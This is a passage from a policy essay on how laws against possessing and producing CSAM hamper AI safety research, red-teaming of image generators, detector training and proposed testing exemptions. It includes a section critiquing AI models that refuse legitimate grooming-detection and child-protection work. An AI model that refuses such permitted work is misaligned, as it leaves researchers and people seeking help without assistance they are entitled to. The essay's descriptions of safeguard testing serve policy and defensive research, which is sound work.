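The exceptions favor large companies. A platform that finds CSAM among its users' uploads may in some cases be allowed to convert the images into numerical summaries and train a detector on the summaries, but a university laboratory has no user uploads to work from.

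Hash lists are closed for a good reason, since an offender who could consult one would learn which images investigators already knew about. A public service that only reported whether an image was listed would have the same problem. A hotline could instead check whole datasets on behalf of people who identify themselves, which would have been enough for Russo. Google already shares detection tools with other companies and with nonprofits, but an independent developer may not know about them or qualify to use them.

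### Searching LAION-5B without looking

In 2023 David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched for CSAM in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image models. The dataset consists of billions of links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. Thiel would have had to download the suspicious pictures to look at them himself, and the federal ban on possessing CSAM has no exception for research.

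He used software to make the comparison instead. The study relied mainly on hashing tools such as PhotoDNA, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. These tools report matches without anyone having to open the file. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully handle such images, helped validate the results on its own system. Stanford reported the links to both the Centre and NCMEC.

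The study found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organizations validated 1,008, as 404 Media reported at the time. Nobody outside Stanford had confirmed the other 2,218, but that doesn't mean they were false alarms. The suspected instances made up fewer than one in 1.5 million of the dataset's more than five billion entries. The share in NudeNet was about one in 1,000, perhaps because many of its pictures came from adult websites.

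Thiel's method could not establish how much CSAM the dataset contained. Hash matching finds only known images, and no tool can check a picture that has disappeared from the web since LAION, the dataset's creator, collected the link. LAION withdrew the dataset after the study and later published a cleaned version. It removed 2,236 links that matched lists from its partners (404 Media). That is more than twice the number validated in 2023, which suggests that the earlier figure was low, although the partners' lists may have grown since then.

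The study also couldn't show what any particular model had learned from these images. A developer might have filtered the dataset before training on it or used only part of it. Even if a model was trained on all of it, finding an image in the training data doesn't show how the model would behave without that image. Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether removing, for example, 99.9% of the CSAM from a dataset would stop a model from learning to produce it. Cleaning the dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it.

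The ban on viewing CSAM made Thiel's results less certain but didn't prevent his research. He worked at a well-known institute that had the right tools and a hotline willing to check its results. A graduate student with the same idea but no such contacts might have had to drop it.

### Waiting for partners at Thorn

Engineers usually improve a classifier by examining its errors and adjusting it, but Thorn's engineers can't look at what their detection models got wrong. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that when a model performs worse than expected, they have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorized to store and review CSAM. David Rust-Smith, a machine learning engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that this "limits the velocity" of the work.

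Rust-Smith didn't say how long the waits are. Ten rounds of corrections would take engineers two working weeks if each answer took a day, but ten weeks if each took a week. The delay matters most for classifiers meant to find new abuse images, since the children in those images may still be in danger.

Thorn would also do more red-teaming if it could. Rust-Smith said it doesn't because "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky" legally. This uncertainty can stop work that may be lawful. Prosecutors could make some of that work possible by clarifying how existing law applies, without any change to the statutes.

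Researchers have reason to fear liability. On a 2024 podcast transcribed in Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn called possessing photographic CSAM "practically a strict liability offense," comparing it with obscenity, which is harder to prove. The law does require knowledge, but that does little to protect a safety tester, who knows what the images are.

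### The 2025 Stanford interviews

Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu interviewed 52 people about AI-generated CSAM between June 2024 and February 2025. They found that legal risk was also hindering red-teaming at mainstream AI model developers (Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Kale and colleagues cite the study as evidence that some developers avoid testing for CSAM altogether.

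Only eight of the 52 worked at online platforms, including AI companies. The rest were mostly staff of nongovernmental organizations, trainers who work with schools, academics, police officers, legislators and NCMEC employees. According to Pfefferkorn, the researchers found people mainly through existing contacts or publicly listed details, and could not get an interview with any vendor that offers AI red-teaming. Such vendors may know more than anyone about which tests clients decline to run.

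The interviews are good evidence that the fear exists. They can't show how many companies have abandoned a test because of it, or how much CSAM their models generated as a result. Companies also have an interest in blaming the law, since it makes a gap in their testing look less like neglect. The explanation is still plausible, because Thorn describes the same problem and has good reason to want better tests.

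Companies publish little about how they test their models. Kale and colleagues looked at 14 widely used image and video generators and found public model documentation for nine. Only the documentation for OpenAI's two Sora video models reported any evaluation for CSAM. Kale and colleagues caution that companies may have safeguards they haven't documented, and Mithani suggests that companies may keep quiet about their testing for fear of legal consequences. Anthropic told her that its own experts red-team for child sexual exploitation. Its models didn't generate images at the time, so its testers faced much less legal risk than those at a company with an image generator.

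Outside researchers can also lose their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. It summarizes a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for such work. The review covered AI safety research in general. A researcher testing child-safety rules faces a further risk, because the company might also report her to NCMEC.

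### Testing with substitutes

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, notes that red-teamers may have to stick to content and behavior they can test lawfully. Researchers often use a proxy, a harmless subject that stands in for the illegal one.

Kale and colleagues tested whether an image model can combine two things that never appear together in its training data. They trained models on pictures of blond people without glasses and of people with glasses who weren't blond. The models could still generate blond people wearing glasses. A team that includes Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, got a similar result after automatically removing about 94% of the pictures of children from a model's training data. The model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

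These results give developers reason not to rely on partial cleaning of training data, and researchers could get them without breaking the law. But glasses are a crude substitute for abusive content. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that a model may represent abusive content differently from the proxy, and that offenders may behave in ways the proxy doesn't capture. A researcher could then overstate how well a safeguard works or miss the way it fails.

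Mai and colleagues describe an audit that asked 155 face-swapping services to put adults' faces on nude images. About 70% complied. Nobody in the United States could lawfully run the same audit with photographs of children, so the equivalent figure is unknown. Many of the services that complied would presumably do the same with children's photographs, but some may have separate protections for minors, which the audit didn't test.

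*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to test, without generating any images, whether someone has adapted an image model to produce CSAM. Its researchers never possessed CSAM or a model specialized for it, and demonstrated the method on other tasks. They used Thorn's detection software to remove anything suspicious from their adult images. Companies that host downloadable models could screen uploads this way without breaking the law, provided that an authorized organization first confirms that the method works on models adapted to produce CSAM.

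Such methods let researchers learn some of what the law otherwise prevents them from learning. They work better for finding models that offenders have built for abuse than for measuring how often a mainstream image generator's safeguards fail. Mai and colleagues conclude that neither England and Wales nor the United States yet offers researchers a widely available, lawful way to test whether a system can generate CSAM.

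### When a model refuses

The law on images hardly affects a researcher who works with grooming transcripts. Her more likely problem is that a model refuses her request or a provider suspends her account.

None of the studies in this section measured how often models refuse grooming detection, forensic analysis of chats or prevention work. Kale and colleagues and Mai and colleagues studied only images and video, and the Stanford finding concerned red-teaming. General tests of over-refusal are a poor substitute because they mostly use short, harmless questions that only sound dangerous. A model might answer them all and still refuse to read 500 messages in which an adult really is pressuring a child.

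Measuring the rate would be much easier than testing an image generator. Researchers have studied grooming chats for years, including conversations between offenders and adult volunteers who posed as children. A researcher could give the same chats to several models, ask each to mark the suspicious messages, and count complete answers, partial answers and refusals. She should get the providers' permission first, because uploading hundreds of these chats could easily get her account suspended.

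An overall refusal rate could still be misleading. Suppose a police analyst gives a model 400 batches of messages and it refuses eight of them, or 2%. If it refused those because they were the most explicit, the analyst may lose the best evidence. For a tool that warns children, a model that skips the worst conversations could be more dangerous than one that refuses every conversation, because the developer might not notice the refusals.

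How much harm a refusal does also depends on what the person does next. The researcher could try another provider, train an ordinary classifier, or run an open model on her own computer. A small charity that wants help with a leaflet for parents can write it without AI. A refusal could do more harm when someone worried about his own sexual thoughts about children asks a chatbot where to get help, because he may not ask anyone else if it simply refuses. OpenAI's newer warnings, which direct such users to support, are a better response, although no public evidence yet shows how many people seek help because of them.

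### Victims and reviewers

Kale and colleagues describe at length how the restrictions hold back their field, but still call them "ethical and necessary." Their support is more persuasive because several of them work at Thorn, which the restrictions also hold back.

The NudeNet dataset shows why access to CSAM needs limits. For six years, people who downloaded the dataset for research received pictures of identified abuse victims, including survivors in Canada and the United States. Most of the downloaders probably never knew, but the survivors had no say in who got the pictures. If every laboratory that wanted to build a detector could hold CSAM, there would be many more copies and more places from which they could leak.

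Testing a generator can create a new victim or harm an existing one. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) write in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the harms of AI-generated material include revictimizing known survivors and creating sexual images of children nobody had abused before. A tester can't be sure in advance that a generated face won't resemble a real child's.

Reviewers also need protection. Kale and colleagues cite evidence of trauma among content moderators, police officers and data labelers, and say that the effect of AI-generated CSAM on red-teamers still needs study. Blurring images and automating some tests can reduce what people have to see. Changing the criminal law would not, and it could expose more people by making testing more common.

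These are strong reasons to limit who can hold or generate CSAM, even though the limits will delay safety tools. I find them much less persuasive as a justification for the other burdens. Keeping Russo out of his email for months protected no victim, because Google already had the files and could have blocked them.

The strongest concern about the grooming transcripts is the privacy of the children who wrote half of the messages. They probably never agreed to let an AI company store their conversations or let its staff read them. The researcher can replace names, schools and other identifying details before she uploads anything, or run a model on her own computer so that the messages never leave it. A provider worried about the children's privacy could ask her to take these precautions and then help her.

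## Whether researchers and testers can be exempted safely

The United Kingdom has passed a law that could protect people from prosecution when they test whether an AI model produces CSAM. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) allows the Secretary of State, a government minister, to make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to listed offenses. The act became law on April 29, 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), and section 111 came into force two months later.

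The section protects testers only after the minister makes the regulations and then authorizes each tester under them. In May the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still described the defense as a "delegated power," and it is unclear whether ministers have used that power since. Until they do, a British company that deliberately tests its image model for CSAM takes the same legal risk as before.

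### What the UK defense would cover

The act lets the minister choose the testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), which announced the plan, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The act does not exclude university laboratories or independent researchers, but they might have to pay, because the regulations can include fees to recover the government's costs.

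An authorized person could investigate whether someone had made or adapted a technology, such as a suspicious model found online, to create prohibited material. They could also test whether an ordinary commercial image generator can produce it. The defense would cover activities "in connection with" testing, which should include keeping an image long enough to assess it. It is less clear whether the defense would cover training a detector on the images afterward, which child-safety engineers might well want to do.

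The regulations can attach conditions to an authorization, allow the minister to suspend or withdraw it, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The act doesn't specify the conditions. The government promised to bring together experts on AI and child safety to help design them, so that illegal images don't leak and researchers get support.

The defense would also cover some text. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the original bill covered only tests for CSAM. Ministers widened it to include extreme pornography, nonconsensual intimate images, and advice on grooming techniques. British law makes it an offense to possess written advice about sexually abusing children, so a tester who saved a chatbot's answer could commit a crime even if the model produced no images.

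The same act creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. That offense was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is in force, a tester may need a defense just to keep a suspect model on a computer. The act includes defenses for people who are preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, but the accused has to prove that one applies.

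The testing defense is optional. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed it but wants testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

### Exceptions in the EU and Arkansas

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish people who produce or possess CSAM "without right." According to its preamble, countries may provide a defense, but don't have to, for conduct with a medical, scientific or similar purpose and for hotlines that handle reports. Germany exempts people who possess the material solely to carry out official or professional duties, but the exemption doesn't cover producing it, which testing an image generator can involve.

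A British tester would have written permission before starting, while a tester in a country with only a general scientific defense might have to convince a prosecutor afterward that the work was science. The EU's new ban on AI systems without adequate safeguards leaves these national rules in place, so how far a provider can test its safeguards depends on the country.

Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, according to Mithani. The exception gives no protection from federal law, so federal prosecutors could still charge a company for a test that Arkansas exempts. Adopting the same exception in every state would not reduce that risk.

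### What Congress and the Justice Department could do

Pfefferkorn told Mithani that Congress could help most by passing a narrow safe harbor for red-teaming. She recommends a short bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. A statute would protect testers until Congress repealed it, and Congress could write it to block state prosecutions and victims' lawsuits over authorized tests.

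The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a promise not to prosecute. It did something similar in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But security research usually leaves nothing illegal behind, whereas a tester who finds that an image generator's safeguards fail may have just created an illegal image. A policy on CSAM would have to specify what the tester does with that image.

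A later administration could also withdraw the policy. Federal law sets no time limit for prosecuting most CSAM felonies, so prosecutors could then charge people for tests they had run while the policy was in force. Courts sometimes dismiss charges against people who relied on an official assurance, but few engineers would want to depend on that. The policy also would not stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or private plaintiffs from suing.

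An executive order would be just as easy to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office, including one that had led to a government report on the legal barriers to testing for CSAM. The department could instead make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn points out that this doesn't scale. Such agreements would also favor companies with well-connected lawyers.

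In its April 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks states to protect good-faith efforts to detect and report CSAM, preserve evidence, conduct safety research and red-teaming, and develop child-protection technology. At the federal level, it asks for "clear protections for good-faith image-based red teaming," working with the Justice Department.

The proposal would deny protection to "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct," but generating CSAM is unlawful, so a legislature would have to specify which unlawful acts it was excusing. The blueprint also describes the safe harbor as protection for providers and doesn't explain whether independent researchers would qualify. OpenAI wants states to make clear that trying to produce CSAM is a crime even when a model refuses. Unless the safe harbor covered outside researchers, they could then be prosecuted for testing a model's refusals even if the safeguards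 worked.

### Two bills that protect other work

Two bills in Congress would protect companies that handle CSAM for good reasons, but neither would let anyone generate it in a test. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025, concerns training data. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary practices for finding and removing known CSAM, and would legally protect companies that follow them in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

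The bill could remove one reason for a developer not to scan its data. But scanning training data also led to Amazon's million mistaken reports, so the practices should require a developer to check its matches before reporting them. The protection probably wouldn't have helped Mark Russo much with his NudeNet files, because independent developers can't get hash lists.

The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect cloud companies that store CSAM as evidence for police and prosecutors. To qualify, a company would need a contract with the agency, end-to-end encryption, strict limits on employee access and an annual audit. According to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), the Senate passed the bill, and on May 21, 2026, the House was holding it "at the desk" and had not sent it to a committee.

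Under the bill, a company that stores evidence would lose this protection if it was negligent. Existing law is more lenient with providers that report users to NCMEC, which keep their immunity even if they are negligent. The bill's security rules would also suit a testing exemption.

### Objections to a testing exemption

An offender might pretend to be a tester. The risk is greatest if the law protects anyone who claims to have acted in good faith, since someone arrested with AI-generated abuse images could say he had been testing a model. If the law protects only people who got permission beforehand, the police can check whether he had it. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. An offender could still apply for such a job, so the company would also need to record what each tester did.

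A law can exempt testing and still hold companies liable for the products they release. Some people in Congress object that a safe harbor would help large technology companies that deserve punishment, an argument Pfefferkorn has heard in Washington. But a company that has never tested its image generator can say it didn't know how often the safeguards failed. If it tests the generator, finds that one request in 50 gets through and releases it anyway, victims have much better evidence against it. People who want more liability for AI companies therefore have a good reason to support testing.

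That argument depends on whether victims can use the test results in court. If they can, some companies will test less or avoid writing down what they find. But an exemption that keeps the results out of court hides evidence of carelessness. Legislators could let victims use results about flaws that a company left unfixed, while protecting a company that fixed what it found.

Companies also worry about how outsiders will read the results. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) notes that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts (a 50% failure rate) than in 10 million (0.005%). A company that tests more thoroughly might report more failures than a careless competitor. The Tech Coalition represents the companies being tested, but it is right that raw counts can mislead.

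Limiting the exemption to a company's staff and contractors would shut out independent researchers. xAI could hire testers, for instance, but a charity that suspected Grok was still producing abusive images could not check. The British approach is better here because a minister could authorize a charity without asking xAI. The charity would still need access to the model, and xAI could close its account for breaking the terms of service.

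Testing can also harm the people who do it, and a generated image might resemble a real child. Both risks grow with the number of images. Suppose 50 companies each ran four tests a year, with 10,000 requests per test, and 1% of the requests produced an illegal image. The tests would produce 20,000 illegal images a year, more than three times as many AI-generated images as the Internet Watch Foundation counted in the first half of 2026. Software could assess and delete most of them before anyone saw them. A tester who only needs to know whether a safeguard can fail could also stop after the first few failures.

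### Employers, licenses, secure facilities and audits

An exemption can limit who runs the tests, where they run them, and how outsiders check the work.

| Limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment or a contract with the developer | Police can easily check who is covered | The developer chooses who may test its model |
| Government license | Can include charities and universities, and the government can withdraw it | May be slow or expensive to get |
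| Secure facility | Keeps illegal images in a few places | Makes testing slower, and small groups may not get a place |
| Outside audit | Can reveal careless handling or excessive testing | May come only after images have leaked |

A license is the best starting point because it prevents developers from choosing all their own critics and offenders from authorizing themselves. The license could require a secure facility for tests likely to produce illegal images, and let tests that use lawful substitutes take place in ordinary offices. A child-protection hotline could run the facility because it already has secure systems and trained staff, but US hotlines would need new legal authority to generate CSAM.

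An audit should check a sample of the test records against the license, including how many images the testers made and when they deleted them. Auditors wouldn't usually need to see the images.

### Testing without producing an image

*Evaluation without Generation*, a paper from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, presents a method for examining the small add-on files that people use to adapt downloadable image models. Many add-ons are harmless, such as those that imitate watercolor styles, but offenders also make and trade add-ons for producing CSAM. The method feeds random noise to the adapted model, records how its inner layers respond, and stops before producing an image. A classifier then compares the response with those of add-ons whose purpose is known.

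WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, reports 100% accuracy in identifying add-ons specialized for CSAM. The underlying paper's tests covered 18, 34 and 74 of these add-ons for three image models. A method that missed 15% of such add-ons would still have about a one-in-20 chance of catching all 18 in the smallest group. The paper cautions against treating the results as a promise of near-perfect detection in real use.

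The method also flagged some harmless add-ons. The error rate was under 1% for two of the image models and 4.2% for the third, on which the researchers had run far fewer noise samples. It flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the add-ons for adult pornography as well, though some of those may have been trained on CSAM.

Suppose a website receives 100,000 add-ons in a month and 100 of them are specialized for CSAM. If the method catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 1,100 add-ons, of which only 9% are illegal. If it wrongly flags 4.2% of the rest, only about 2% of the flagged add-ons are illegal. The website can't settle a doubtful case by generating a picture. It could block every flagged add-on, including about 1,000 legal ones even at the 1% rate, or send the doubtful ones to an organization with legal authority to test them. So even this method works better if somebody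 has an exemption.

A second method looks for patterns in the numbers stored in the add-on itself, without running the model. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this on 957 harmless add-ons they had trained, including 300 on faces of different ages. When the software compared two add-ons from different age groups, it correctly judged which was more likely to belong to a given group about 99% of the time.

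Africa and colleagues never tested the method on add-ons made for CSAM. Recognizing that an add-on was trained on children's faces is useful but doesn't show that it was made for CSAM, because someone might have made it to illustrate a children's book. The method could help a website choose which add-ons to examine first. The website can't rely on uploaders' descriptions for that, because only about a fifth of the 63,288 public add-ons that Africa and colleagues surveyed came with detailed training records.

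Together, these methods could remove much of the need for exemptions at websites that host other people's add-ons. They do little for OpenAI or xAI, which need to know whether an ordinary user can get a general-purpose model to produce an illegal image despite its safeguards. According to the press release, the MIT method determines whether a model can produce CSAM, but the paper's claim is limited to detecting add-ons trained directly on the prohibited material.

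The MIT team accessed the CSAM add-ons only through authorized organizations. In the UK, once the offense of possessing such models takes effect, a company that keeps an add-on for study after learning what it is may have to rely on the crime-prevention defense.

### Protecting researchers' accounts

Google suspended Mark Russo under its own terms of service, so neither a criminal exemption nor a promise from the Justice Department would have given him his email back. Researchers therefore need protection from companies as well as from prosecutors.

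A company could let researchers register a project before they upload sensitive material. If a scan then found something illegal, the company would block the file, keep the researcher's other services running and have someone contact her. It would still have to report any apparent CSAM, but it could include her explanation in the report. The Tech Coalition has already written a template for reporting CSAM that testers generate, which companies can use to tell NCMEC that the report has no ordinary suspect or victim. A similar label for research datasets would help the police decide which reports to investigate first.

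An offender could register a fake project, but registration needn't permit anyone to keep CSAM or get prohibited answers from a model. If it only preserves access to email while the company investigates, an offender gains little from it.

Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom's new rules would require platforms that host user-shared content to permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM or grooming children. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They include exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images. A researcher who shared a dataset with a colleague before discovering abuse images in it would need a similar exception.

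### What would change for ordinary users

A testing exemption lets selected people see what a model does when its safeguards fail. It doesn't change what the public may request, so OpenAI and Anthropic could support every proposal described here and keep their fixed rules against sexual content about minors.

Testing could still change how much lawful material a provider blocks around that line. Suppose a provider accepts requests with at most a 1 in 100 chance of producing an illegal image, and refuses requests for pediatric medical illustrations because it fears the chance is 1 in 50. If authorized testers find that the chance is 1 in 1,000, the provider can start accepting them. The testers might instead find that it is 1 in 20, which would mean the provider was right to refuse.

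A law would have to protect providers when they answer requests from the public to directly change what they refuse. For example, it could shield a provider from lawsuits if it helped in good faith with what it believed was child-protection work, but the person asking was an offender who had lied. OpenAI's request for state protection of efforts to "develop child protection technologies" might cover this, depending on how a legislature wrote it. The UK defense, the Arkansas exception and the two bills in Congress would not cover it.

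The researcher with the grooming transcripts needs no exemption herself, but the UK defense might help her indirectly by letting testers check whether a model gives advice on grooming. If a provider knew its model would mark suspicious messages without coaching an offender, it would have less reason to refuse her.
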